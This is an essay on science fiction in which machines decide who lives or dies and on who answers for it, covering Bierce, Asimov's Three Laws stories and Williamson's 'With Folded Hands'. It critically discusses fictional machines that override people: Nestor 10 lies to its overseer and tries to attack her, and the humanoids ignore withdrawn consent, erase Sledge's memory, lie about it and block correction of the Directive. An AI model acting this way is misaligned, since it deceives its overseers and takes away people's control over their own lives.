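# Fiction about machines that decide who lives and dies, and who answers for it

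## What counts as a machine's decision, and who can answer for it

Science fiction has included stories about machines with power over human lives since before the word "robot" existed. In some of them, a machine kills because it breaks down or because somebody orders it to. In others, the machine chooses whether a person lives or dies. The characters then have to work out who should answer for the death: the maker, the trainer, the commander, the owner, the public that wanted the machine, or the machine itself. Often they never do, and the reader is left to decide.

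In each of the novels and stories discussed below, from Isaac Asimov's robot fiction to works about weapons and driverless cars, at least one life depends on a machine's choice, and the circumstances are described in enough detail to argue about. The works were chosen more for their disagreement than for their fame. They point to different culprits, and some conceal one. The selection is therefore useful for comparing answers, but it can't show how often writers give each one. Where a film differs from the book, this report follows the book.

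### Orders, rules and judgements

A lift that goes to the fourth floor when somebody presses 4 is executing an order, not making a decision. A speed camera does slightly more, because it sorts passing cars into those it reports and those it ignores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) uses the camera as an example of a device that applies the same measure to everyone, whatever their circumstances. A joyrider gets a ticket, and so does a man driving his bleeding daughter to hospital. The speed limit here is a fixed rule, meaning an instruction the machine must follow whatever the particular case. A police officer might wave the father through out of compassion, meaning a response to a particular person's suffering even where a rule gives no ground for it. According to the same entry, when public offices automate such rulings, discretion moves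 from the official at the counter to the managers and computer experts who turn the policy into code.

A machine that weighs outcomes predicts what will follow from each option, ranks the results and picks one. The encyclopedia's example is a future bomb-disposal robot that must decide for itself which bomb to defuse first so that the fewest people get hurt.

From here on, a machine decision means a choice between outcomes that a story presents as the machine's own, rather than one it only carries out. By this definition, the bomb robot makes a decision but the lift does not. Machines that follow rules are harder to classify, and fiction has made much use of them. Even a robot that must obey, such as one of Asimov's under the Three Laws of Robotics, has to judge whether a rule applies to what it encounters.

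In 2006, the philosopher James Moor made similar distinctions for real computers. An implicit ethical agent has its developers' values built into its design, as a cash machine has security built in. An explicit ethical agent uses an ethical model to work out what it ought to do. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgement, as a person can, and Moor thought that no computer of the time qualified as one.

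Writers can present the machine as a tool, whose user is responsible for what it does, as a servant that understands what it is doing but cannot refuse, or as a person with its own reasons. The role need not match how the machine works. An author can give a name and a pleasant voice to a machine that only applies a rule, and readers will then tend to blame it for a choice that somebody else made years earlier.

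### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean different things, as an ordinary accident shows. A woman parks on a steep street and pulls the handbrake. An hour later the brake cable snaps, and the car rolls downhill and breaks a neighbour's leg. The week before, a mechanic signed off the brakes without looking at them. The owner of the garage was abroad at the time.

The woman has causal responsibility, meaning that she brought about the outcome, whether or not she was at fault. The mechanic and the cable have it too. Blameworthiness means deserving blame, and it requires some knowledge and some control. Of the people in this accident, only the mechanic looks blameworthy. A court may still make the garage owner pay. The owner then has liability, a legal burden to pay or be punished, which can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The neighbour wants to know how a car with a rotten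 cable passed its inspection. If the garage's manager must explain to him what happened and answer for it, the manager has accountability, even if he was at home that day.

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the encyclopedia's entry on computing. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, be able to consider the possible consequences, and be free to act without outside compulsion. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds a shorter version in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and traces it back at least to Aristotle: people answer for their actions because they can understand the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour.

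The knowledge condition causes the most trouble in stories about inventors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. The mechanic did not know about the cable either, but on one proposal that the entry discusses, his ignorance does not excuse him because he could have looked and is at fault for not knowing. The same reply can be made to an inventor who protests that he never foresaw what his machine would do, and whether he is to blame then depends largely on whether he could have found out.

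Luck also affects blame. If the cable had held for another year, the mechanic would have done the same thing, but nobody would be angry with him over a broken leg. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether a lucky wrongdoer deserves less blame or merely escapes it. The stock example is an assassin whose bullet is deflected by a passing bird. Fiction strongly favors one side without arguing for it, because the plot nearly always includes a death, and readers meet the careless engineer when his carelessness kills someone.

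A machine can certainly cause things, but opinions differ on whether it can occupy any of the other positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing sets out the main views. Daniel Dennett thought that HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could bear moral responsibility because it can reflect on its own beliefs and desires. Critics answer that nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders suggested in 2004 treating artificial agents roughly as people treat dogs. People rarely hold a dog morally responsible for the damage it does, but they do correct it, and they can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly.

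Floridi and Sanders call this accountability, but it involves less than the manager's accountability above, since neither the dog nor the deleted program explains anything to anyone. Deborah Johnson worries that such views draw attention away from the people who built and deployed the system. Her worry seems even more apt for fiction than for engineering, because an author can have the robot switched off on the last page, and a reader may then feel that someone has been punished.

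### The trolley problem and four questions

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people on the track, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. More generally, trolley problems are thought experiments in which someone can either let several people die or act so that fewer die. Philippa Foot posed the case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson named it. Philosophers are mostly interested in the variants, because people who would turn the tram are often unwilling to save the five in other ways, for example by pushing a bystander into its path.

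Many machine stories look like the trolley problem with a computer at the lever. The likeness is real but it can mislead. The thought experiment supplies its two options ready-made, and anyone who asks why the brakes failed, or who let five people onto the line, is spoiling the exercise. Readers of a story are entitled to ask. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Who fixed the options? If a machine can only choose between deaths, somebody may have built, budgeted or commanded the situation that way.
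2. Who wrote or taught the rule? A written rule has an author. A machine may also take its priorities from data or from a trainer, who may not know what it has picked up.
3. Who could have stopped it? This is a question about control, and it takes in bystanders and owners as well as operators.
4. Who answers afterwards? The person who has to explain, or to pay, may be nobody the first three questions turned up.

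When people look for someone to blame for a machine's decision, they may find no one who seems to deserve it (a responsibility gap) or many people who each contributed a little (the problem of many hands).

The answers also depend on framing, the choices of narrator, form and omission by which an author directs blame or sympathy. Readers could blame different people for the same death depending on whether they learn of it from the victim's friend or from a maintenance log. Omission is the hardest of these choices to notice. If a story includes a robot and a corpse but no manufacturer, the robot looks like the only source of the crime.

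### A killing at the chessboard

Ambrose Bierce's 1899 short story *Moxon's Master* (Standard Ebooks edition) is a good test case for these questions because it is short and nobody can be sure what happens in it. The unnamed narrator, visiting the inventor Moxon, asks whether he seriously believes that a machine thinks. The narrator defines a machine as something that man has made and controls, and Moxon replies, "When it does not control him."

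A thumping comes from the workshop next door. Moxon hurries in, the narrator hears a scuffle and a hoarse "Damn you!", and Moxon returns with four parallel scratches on his cheek. He explains that a machine lost its temper. The narrator suspects a woman, makes a joke about gloves and leaves. Out in the rain he comes to accept Moxon's theory that all matter is alive and conscious, so he turns back, lets himself in and opens the workshop door.

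Moxon is playing chess against a squat figure in a crimson fez. The narrator sees the figure only from behind, and after a while decides it must be an automaton. Moxon calls checkmate, gets up quickly and steps behind his chair. The figure begins to whirr and shake, then lunges across the table and grabs Moxon by the throat. The candle goes out. In a white flash, the narrator sees Moxon on the floor with the iron hands still round his neck, then blacks out.

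The narrator wakes three days later in hospital, with Moxon's metalworker, Haley, at the bedside. Haley says he carried the narrator out of the burning house and that lightning probably started the fire. The narrator insists that he saw the automaton murder its inventor. But he tells the reader that this was many years ago, and that he would answer less confidently today.

Bierce gives evidence both for and against calling the killing a machine's decision. Before the attack the figure shrugs as if irritated and strikes the table with its fist, like a bad loser, which suggests a choice made in anger. But the whirring reminds the narrator of a mechanism that has slipped its regulating part, like a ratchet wheel whose catch has jumped out. If so, the automaton chose nothing and has only causal responsibility, like the brake cable. The killer's face, seen in the flash, is painted, so it would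 have worn its look of tranquil thought, as over a chess problem, whatever the machinery behind it was doing.

If the automaton is real, Moxon determined what it could do. He invented a chess player with hands that could kill, and he set it a game it could lose. He had also been warned by the trouble earlier that evening, which by his own account came from his folly in leaving a machine running with nothing to act upon. After checkmate he stepped behind the chair, apparently as a precaution against more trouble. Moxon was the victim, but he is also the most likely person to blame because he had both knowledge and control.

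The rule is harder to trace, because nobody in the story mentions any instruction about sparing human beings. Moxon's theory is that matter absorbs some of the intelligence and purpose of the person who makes it into an instrument. If he is right, the machine got its temper from whoever built it, and two men had access to the workshop. In the hospital the narrator calls the automaton a product of Haley's skill, and Haley does not deny it.

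Moxon had apparently stopped the machine by hand once before. The narrator might have tried to stop it this time. Standing in the doorway, he strongly senses a coming tragedy and stays because he might be of use to his friend, but he moves only after the machine's hands have closed on Moxon.

Moxon is buried before the narrator wakes, the house has burned, and Bierce mentions no inquest. If anyone has to answer for what happened, it is the narrator, who neither built the machine nor touched it. Haley tells him he may have to do a little explaining, since nobody knows how he came to be there.

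All of that assumes the chess player is really a machine, and there are reasons to doubt it. In its introduction to the story, the publisher Library of America (2018) recalls the Turk, a chess-playing figure that fooled audiences for nearly eighty years with an adult chess master hidden in its cabinet. Bierce's player wears a fez, sits on what is apparently a box and has no visible legs. If a person was operating it from inside, the automaton was a tool and that person is to blame.

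Several scholars have tried to identify the person inside the machine in "Moxon's Master". In 1985 E. F. Bleiler proposed a jealous mistress, citing the scratches and the joke about gloves. Rottensteiner (1988), in *Who Was Really Moxon's Master?*, argued that it was Haley, who was jealous of the young visitor and also set the fire. Canty (1996), in *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"*, also has Haley inside, but thinks that he and Moxon were staging a mock murder to convert the narrator when real lightning struck.

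Rottensteiner's version explains why Haley was at the house on such a night and why he wants to learn what the witness knows. It explains less well why a murderer would carry that witness out of the fire; Rottensteiner can only suggest that Haley did not want a second death on his conscience. He also takes the word "master" in the title as a clue, referring to Haley as a master craftsman. The original title may not have contained that clue. A bibliographic listing, Author Wars' *A Night at Moxon's*, gives the story that title in 1899 and the familiar one only from 1910, though Bierce could have planted the hint when he renamed it. Canty's version works only if the protruding eyes and tongue were acting or the narrator's mistake.

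Bierce's framing prevents any of these readings from prevailing, because all the evidence comes from one witness, who knows little about chess, sees the killer's face for an instant, and recovers the memory in what he calls an ailing brain. Library of America reports that the human-culprit readings have won little acceptance, and concedes at most that Bierce deliberately left Haley's part ambiguous. The science-fiction critic Damon Knight mocked the dispute by accusing Moxon's brother's dentist, on the ground that Bierce suspiciously never mentions either man.

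Knight has a point, and it applies to anyone looking for the humans a story leaves out. A person's absence is evidence only if the author has left open the possibility that they were involved. Bierce does this with Haley, who is the only outsider allowed into the workshop, has the skill to build the machine, and is habitually silent. Nobody accounts for his whereabouts until he appears at the bedside.

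## Asimov's robots and rules ranked in a fixed order

Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in 1940 at the age of 20, gave his robots the instruction missing from "Moxon's Master", to spare human life. He was bored with plots in which robots destroy their creators. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes his description of what he wrote about instead: "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Engineers fit dangerous machines with safeguards, and Asimov and the editor John W. Campbell devised one in three parts, the Three Laws of Robotics:

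1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

In "Robbie", the opening story of Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a mother worries that some part of her daughter's robot nursemaid will come loose and make it go berserk. Her husband replies that the robot would stop working long before anything could alter the First Law. He calls harm to a human "a mathematical impossibility" and adds that an engineer overhauls Robbie twice a year.

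The father and mother are both worrying about the wrong thing. In the three works below, other people are in danger because someone adjusts the Laws, cuts them or finds a way around them, not because a part comes loose.

### The robot that walked in circles

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the first story to set out the Laws, each Law produces a "potential" in the robot's brain, a pressure towards or away from some action. The strength of the pressure varies. An urgent order creates more than a casual one, and a great danger to the robot creates more than a slight one. The First Law overpowers the other two, but those two can come close enough in strength to cancel out, so a robot does not always just follow the highest-ranked Law that applies.

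The story takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, arrived twelve hours ago to report on reopening an abandoned mining station. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sent their only modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, it has not come back. Donovan has tracked its signal and found that the robot had circled the pool four times in two hours.

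The men can't just go and get it, because their suits protect them from direct sunlight for only twenty minutes. They ride through the station's tunnels on two antique robots, which move only with a human on their shoulders, and come out in the shadow of a cliff about three miles from the pool. Speedy lurches towards them, recites Gilbert and Sullivan, and runs away, which makes Donovan think it is drunk.

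Powell asks exactly how Donovan worded the order. As far as Donovan remembers, he said they needed some selenium, told Speedy where to find it and told it to go. He gave the order without urgency because the job seemed routine, so the Second Law had only a weak effect on Speedy.

The Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, is unusually strong in Speedy. An SPD robot costs as much as a battleship, and according to the advance notices, the model has a heightened aversion to danger. Powell deduces that carbon monoxide is seeping out of the ground near the pool, where it would corrode a robot's iron body. As Speedy approached, the danger grew until self-protection exactly balanced the order. Speedy has been circling at that distance ever since, with half its brain malfunctioning.

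A toy calculation, with numbers that do not come from Asimov, shows why the balance lasts. Let r be the robot's distance from the pool. Suppose the order pulls it inwards with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it outwards with a strength of 6/r, which grows as the robot gets closer. The two are equal at r = 3. At r = 4 the push is 1.5, so the robot moves in, and at r = 2 the push is 3, so it backs out. Wherever it starts, it ends up three units from the pool. The forces balance at every point at that distance, which explains why the robot's path is a circle, though not why it keeps walking.

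If Donovan had given a more emphatic order, with a pull of 6, say, the balance point would have moved in to r = 1, perhaps close enough for Speedy to reach the selenium. A robot with a weaker Third Law, and so a push of only 2/r, would have got equally close on Donovan's casual order. Speedy got stuck because the order was careless and his Third Law had been strengthened; neither would have been enough alone. If the Laws worked as a checklist, the Second would have overridden the Third at every distance, so Speedy would not have circled. He would have walked into the gas and either returned with the selenium or fallen apart.

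Donovan suggests driving Speedy out by making the danger worse. The men go back for jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide when heated, and the antique robots throw the jars so they burst behind Speedy. Speedy runs towards the men, slows down, and drifts back. In the toy version, the acid raises the push from 6/r to 8/r and moves the balance point out from r = 3 to r = 4, but the balance point returns to 3 once the gas disperses. After hours wasted on the attempt, Powell sees that they can only shift the point of balance.

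Clarke compares Speedy to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and either choose an option at random or move a short distance in any direction and reconsider. The short move would save the donkey, because one pile would then be closer, but it would not save Speedy. Any step off the circle produces a force back towards it, as the acid showed, so only a firm choice to go in or give up would have worked.

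Powell turns to the First Law, which overrides the other two. Donovan insists on a lottery to decide who goes, so Powell proposes that it be the first to name the cube of fourteen, then immediately shouts the answer, which he had worked out beforehand. He rides into the sunlight, gets down, walks until he can't return alive without Speedy's help, and calls out that he is dying.

Speedy hesitates. The antique robot that Powell rode follows him, ignoring his orders to stay away, and Powell stumbles backwards to keep it from rescuing him before Speedy does. Then Speedy grabs Powell's arms, apologises, and carries him into the shade. Donovan later sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

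The men's lives had depended on the selenium from the start, but Donovan didn't tell Speedy this when he gave the order. Powell then puts himself in danger where Speedy can see him. The First Law compels Speedy to save him, though the rescue looks like compassion. The same law makes the antique robot plod after Powell even as he keeps telling it to stop.

Several people helped cause this emergency. The manufacturer, United States Robots and Mechanical Men, presumably strengthened the Third Law to protect an expensive product. Somebody sent two men to Mercury with one modern robot, a decision Donovan calls "criminal". Powell mentions in the last lines that Speedy has yet to go through its field tests, so the men had trusted their lives to an untested machine. Donovan gave the casual order. Nobody had told him about the gas, but he had less excuse for overlooking the strengthened Law, since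 it was in the notices. LitCharts, a study guide, faults the humans for failing to foresee the strengthened Law's effects.

Asimov isn't much interested in who is to blame. He treats the problem of many hands as an engineering puzzle, in which blame no longer matters once the robot works. Powell and Donovan bicker briefly over whose idea the repair was, then drop it. When Powell has to explain what was wrong with Donovan's order, he adds that he is only stating facts. At the end he says of the robot, Speedy, "It wasn't his fault", but neither man asks whose fault it was, and they talk about their next posting.

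### The clause about doing nothing

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people change the First Law. Researchers at Hyper Base, where a government project is developing a new space drive, sometimes have to work near gamma rays. Brief exposure does them little harm, but the rays would quickly destroy a robot. Robots kept rushing in to rescue the researchers, so the project obtained some Nestor robots with a shortened First Law. These robots still could not injure a human being, but they no longer had to prevent harm. According to the study guide CliffsNotes, the change was secret.

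The physicist Gerald Black loses his temper with one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking robots that have the complete Law. Black's swearing makes his order urgent and therefore too strong, whereas Donovan's was too weak, as Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* points out.

Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's expert on robot psychology, comes to find Nestor 10. She first advises scrapping every robot in the group, according to TV Tropes' *Little Lost Robot* page. She then spends five hours interviewing all 63 but cannot tell them apart, because Nestor 10 is lying to her to obey Black.

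LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot* summarises Calvin's argument for why she is so alarmed. Suppose a modified robot holds a heavy weight above a man. It may let go, because it knows it is fast enough to catch the weight before it lands, so letting go will not injure him. Once the weight is falling, gravity would cause the injury, not the robot, and the robot may let it fall because its First Law no longer forbids inaction. Under the complete First Law, the robot could also let go, but it would then have to catch the weight.

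The argument works only if the robot changes its mind halfway. If it had meant all along to let the weight hit the man, dropping it would be an act that injures him, which the shortened Law would still forbid. So the robot can't plan the murder, but it can create a danger innocently and then decline to remove it. Most people would say that anyone who drops a weight over somebody's head takes on a duty to catch it, but the shortened Law doesn't include duties that arise from earlier acts.

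According to Shmoop, Calvin also fears that a robot in this state may resent taking orders from weaker beings and lose the rest of the First Law. Her fear proves justified when she tricks Nestor 10 into revealing itself and it moves to attack her, still trying to carry out Black's order. Gamma rays destroy it before it can hurt her.

The human choice behind the danger is much easier to find here than in "Runaround". Somebody decided that the robots' interference harmed the project more than their protection helped it. The decision was understandable, since the researchers could not work while robots kept dragging them out, and the robots were being wrecked for nothing. But it solved a problem in one workplace by removing a protection for everyone who might ever meet these robots, and Black's outburst only exposed the danger this had created.

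Calvin plainly thinks the change was wrong, but the plot is a hunt for a robot. New Haven Review likens it to a detective story, with experts called in to solve the case. The comparison explains where the blame falls, because all 63 suspects are robots. By the time one of them attacks Calvin, few readers will still be thinking about whoever approved the order for its brain, and Asimov does not follow the attack with an inquiry.

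### A murder that no robot knew about

The killing in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) requires no tampering with the Laws. Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, investigates it on the planet Solaria, whose inhabitants live apart and dread each other's physical company. Somebody has crushed Rikaine Delmarre's skull. The weapon is missing, and a robot at the scene has broken down completely.

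SuperSummary, another study guide, gives the solution. Somebody told the robot, "Give me your arm", and it detached its arm and handed it over. The arm was the murder weapon and was reattached afterwards. Realising that it had helped to kill a man, which the First Law forbids, destroyed the robot's brain.

Leebig, the planet's leading roboticist, is behind the plan. Delmarre had opposed his projects. Leebig also poisons the official investigating the murder, this time using two robots, according to Fandom's *The Naked Sun*. Clarke illustrates the method with an example in which a person tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it. The first does not know that anybody will drink the milk, and the second does not know about the chemical. The drinker dies even though each robot did something that seemed harmless to it.

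A character in the novel angrily accuses roboticists of fraud because the public version of the First Law leaves out the words "to its knowledge". The law only stops a robot from doing what it knows would injure a person, so a robot can still injure someone unknowingly. Asimov used the same gap in his 1958 story "Lenny", in which a robot with a damaged mind brushes aside a man's arm and breaks it, not knowing that bones break.

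The robots' ignorance excuses them from blame and also makes them useful to a murderer. Making them more suspicious wouldn't help much. A robot that refused to serve milk until it had traced every ingredient would be safe but impractical, and Clarke points out that in these stories a robot often can't act without putting someone at some risk.

Leebig also plans to build warships with positronic brains and no crews. The Laws should make such ships useless in battle, but a ship's brain that believed the enemy vessels were also empty would have no reason to hold its fire. A whole fleet could then harm people without knowing it, as the robots in the kitchen did.

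Asimov condemns Leebig, who understood and controlled what he was doing, and Baley accuses him in front of others. But solving the puzzle does not quite settle the blame. Delmarre's wife, Gladia, swung the robot arm, and Leebig had used her without her knowing it. Baley works this out but leaves it out of his public account. When Baley's partner, Daneel, comes to arrest Leebig, Leebig confesses and swallows poison because he cannot bear to have another person near him and does not know that Daneel is a robot.

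So the only people who must explain themselves are a dead man and, potentially, Gladia, a widow whom the detective has decided to protect. She is certainly causally responsible, but the people of Solaria never get to judge whether she deserves any blame.

### Two complaints about the Laws

In a two-part article published in 1993 and 1994, Clarke treats the stories as experiments in design. He concludes that Asimov disproved his own idea, because the stories together show that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot.

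His first reason is that the words need interpreting. Whoever decides what counts as "human" decides whom the First Law protects. "Harm" is also hard to define, and the mind-reading robot of "Liar!" has to consider people's feelings. Robbie has to weigh one harm against another when it knocks the breath out of the little girl while snatching her away from a tractor. Later stories let a robot harm one person to save a greater number. One character explains that the robots go by numbers because weighing people's talent or usefulness would take so long that they would freeze.

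The Laws are also incomplete. Clarke works out several others that the stories depend on, including one that stops a robot from helping to build robots without the Laws and one that makes it do the job it was designed for. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which ranks humanity above any individual. Each addition takes away some of the simplicity that made the Laws attractive. Somebody also has to check that every robot has the Laws it is supposed to have, and that check failed at Hyper Base.

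Clarke's evidence is biased towards failures because Asimov needed plots, and Asimov admitted with relief that the Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying them. Stories about rules that go wrong can show how rules might fail, but they are poor evidence of how often they would. They refute the father's claim of "mathematical impossibility". They are much weaker evidence against the modest claim that built-in rules, one of which saves Powell's life, are worth having alongside other safeguards.

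In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, a 2005 paper, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to what the Laws do to the robot. Her main example comes from Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", whose hero, a robot named Andrew, wants people to accept him as human. Bullies stop Andrew on his way to the library and order him to undress and then take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law outranks the Third, and he can't resist without risking injury to them. A member of the family he once served arrives just in time to save him.

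Anderson thinks the Laws are immoral if Andrew has moral standing, meaning that his interests count for their own sake. She argues that they would be unsatisfactory even if he had none, and borrows her argument from Immanuel Kant. Kant believed that people owe nothing directly to animals but should still treat them well, because cruelty to animals makes people harsher toward each other. The argument applies more strongly the more a robot resembles a person. Anderson notes that the bullies insult Andrew's human rescuer as well.

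One insult is weak evidence that abusing robots makes people cruel, since these men might have been rude to anyone. The scene is more convincing as a criticism of the Second Law, which gives any hostile stranger the same authority as an owner. In an undated interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues describe the aim as ethical machines that do not depend on "preloaded hierarchical laws".

In a note to the journal version of her paper (2007), Anderson concedes that the Laws, strictly speaking, neither permit nor oblige people to do anything. They don't cover human conduct, and she thinks readers naturally take this omission as permission. The same omission appears in all three works above. The Laws govern what Speedy, Nestor 10 and the Solarian robots do, but they contain no instruction for the manufacturer, Hyper Base or Leebig.

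### Laws for the people in charge

In 2009 two engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, rewrote the Laws to fill this gap. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics* (2009) that the popular view of robots had always been "anti-people, pro-robot", holding that robots should take over because people make mistakes. According to the summary in Moral Machines' *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Asimov's Laws leave most of the initiative for safety to the robot, while the new ones cover the whole system of people and machines.

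Their first law forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles", so it might ignore a hacker or politely ask for a superior's confirmation. The third allows a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided it can smoothly hand over control to somebody else.

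The engineers gave practical reasons for the change. Asimov's first two Laws require a robot to recognise human beings and understand open-ended speech, which robots in 2009 could not do reliably. Robots now understand speech much better, but the engineers' legal argument does not depend on the technology. In law a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Clarke had noticed that Asimov makes this search easy, because in most of the stories the manufacturer still owns the robots. Real ownership is seldom so simple, and Clarke wanted legislators to assign liability before anything went wrong.

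Under the new laws, some people whom Asimov does not hold responsible would be at fault. Whoever sent Speedy to Mercury before its field tests broke the first law. Speedy breaks the third, because the way it protects itself leaves the men unable to take control until one of them risks his life. Hyper Base could hardly have argued that its secret change to the Nestors met the highest professional standard. Andrew's bullies would have no authority over him under the second law, because strangers in the street have no role that entitles them to dismantle him.

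In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Murphy reported that hate mail about the revision had already started. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that both Asimov's laws and the revision assume a robot can make moral decisions, when those decisions depend on how people and machines work together. This criticism is fair to Asimov but less fair to Murphy and Woods, whose first law places no duty on the robot.

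Asimov's Laws still influence discussions of how to govern robotics, and Winfield (2017) thought it impossible to address the subject without considering them. Engineers have been less interested in the Laws. HRI Podcast's episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) discusses why hardly anyone had ever tried to put them into a robot.

Asimov's robots cannot decide to break a Law, because it is part of their brains. Murphy and Woods gave up that advantage by writing rules for people, who can break them. Leebig would have ignored their first law. But Murphy and Woods also recommended that robots carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, to help investigators find out what happened. The robot in Delmarre's house had lost its mind and was useless as a witness. A recorder would have shown Baley who asked for the arm, and made it harder for him to shield Gladia from blame.

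## Machines that protect people against their will

The robots that kept rescuing the researchers at Hyper Base were too cautious. If they had judged the danger better than the researchers did, it would be harder to say why the researchers should get their way. Several writers between the 1940s and the 1980s built stories on that difficulty. Their machines protect a town, a country or the whole human race, and continue when people object.

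The case for such a machine runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can prevent harm should prevent it.
2. The machine predicts and prevents harm better than people do.
3. People who object to its protection misjudge their own good.
4. Therefore the machine may override them.

A parent who takes scissors away from a toddler relies on the same reasoning. Philosophers call this paternalism, and hardly anyone minds it for toddlers. For adults, the argument depends mostly on the third premise, because without it an objection would be a reason to stop. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if overriding the person does less harm than it prevents. The argument also leaves out who may overrule the machine if a premise is false.

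### What the humanoids count as harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", first printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), a man named Underhill tries to sell clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One day he walks into a building that wasn't there the week before, where the Humanoid Institute is offering small black machines. Their motto, which they call the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on the planet Wing IV, called the Central, controls them all.

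The humanoids start out helpful. When Underhill drives through cross traffic in a daze, one of them reasonably asks him to respect the stop lights. Another cooks, does his wife Aurora's hair and gives their daughter her music lesson. Then they begin removing dangers. They take the son's football and skates. They keep Aurora away from stoves and knives and confiscate her needles. The new bathroom has taps that only a humanoid can work, in case somebody tries to drown himself. They take away Aurora's novels because the characters are unhappy, and her sweets because a little extra weight shortens life.

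Each removal lowers some risk, so a machine that counted only injuries and years of life would find nothing wrong. It would not count the loss to the daughter, Gay, who is eleven and wants to be a great musician. She gives up the violin because she will never play as well as her new teacher, however hard she practises. Williamson doesn't reject the first premise, but he suggests that it means little until somebody defines harm, and the humanoids' list of harms leaves out having nothing worth doing.

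The humanoids do ask for consent at first. Aurora accepts a free trial, and a humanoid tells Underhill that it can't leave unless she requests it. Another asks him to sign a form handing over his property, while explaining that he has no real choice. Aurora later finds that she can't withdraw her consent. In the text reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, she asks her husband in tears whether they can ever get rid of the machines, and the humanoid at his elbow answers for him that their function is to serve all men forever.

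The third premise is weaker. When the humanoids catch Underhill helping to sabotage the Central, one says he can't tell good from evil and has proved it by opposing the Directive. By that reasoning, no objection could count against the humanoids, because each would be evidence that the objector is incompetent.

The Underhills' lodger, Sledge, is the man who switched the humanoids on. As a young physicist on Wing IV, he published equations that turned out to describe a weapon, and the resulting war killed almost everything on the planet. He built the humanoids to save people from themselves, and sealed the Central against human meddling. He gave himself one privilege, that the humanoids must not touch him or interfere with him unless he asks. He was content with his work until a man crossed a ruined mountain range to shoot him. The humanoids operated on the man's brain, and he woke up smiling.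 Sledge then went to see how other people were living, found them idle and hopeless, and tried to change the Directive. The humanoids ignored his privilege, which ranked below the Directive, and put him on a ship.

Sledge and Underhill build a device above the garage to destroy the Central from 109 light-years away, but it fails. The humanoids have known about it all along and let the men finish because they want to use the invention as a source of power. Sledge collapses, and the machine beside him does nothing because his privilege forbids it to help, so he gives the privilege up. The next day Underhill finds him in hospital with a bandaged head. Sledge says the humanoids are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. A humanoid explains that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their inventor.

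Underhill knows this is a lie, and Williamson gives the reader reason to agree, because the evening before, a humanoid had spoken to Sledge about the man who came to kill him on Wing IV. On the way home, Underhill assures his mechanical driver that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation, then folds his hands on his knees.

Sledge had blamed himself, and he was right to. Ignorance excuses him for the early years, but he stayed on at the Central and even planned how to introduce the service with the least opposition. He also made sure nobody could correct his mistakes. By the end nobody can hold him to account for any of it, because the humanoids have cut out his memory and his remorse, and Underhill resigns himself to them only out of fear.

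The story is hard to answer because Sledge really is happy. Underhill had protested that smothering people with care doesn't make them happy, and the humanoid told him to wait and see. It was right. Anyone who still thinks the surgeons harmed Sledge must count losing the truth about one's own life, or the power to run it, as harm. By that standard, the humanoids are the biggest source of harm in the story. Their defender can reply that people on Wing IV had the power to run their own lives and used it to wreck a planet. Williamson was writing two years after the atomic bombings, and he can't have thought this reply silly.

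Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* is an appreciation of Williamson's story, written for a libertarian society that gave it an award. It treats the story as part of a conversation in which science-fiction authors comment on each other's work. Asimov is the obvious author to compare, since his First Law also ranks protection above obedience. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts Williamson's machines with the older fear that robots would rise up and destroy their makers, and considers eagerness to help the subtler threat. Williamson seems to have softened later. His sequel, *The Humanoids*, is more hopeful than the original, according to the Kirkus Reviews piece of the same title.

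### A definition of murder with no exceptions

The humanoids do their job well, whether or not it should be done. *Watchbird* (Sheckley, 1953) instead challenges the second premise, with flying machines that stop murders before they happen. At first, these machines aren't paternalistic. When a panicking thief is about to shoot a grocer, a watchbird stuns the thief to protect the grocer. John Stuart Mill opposed forcing people for their own good, but he allowed force to stop them from harming others, as the watchbird does here.

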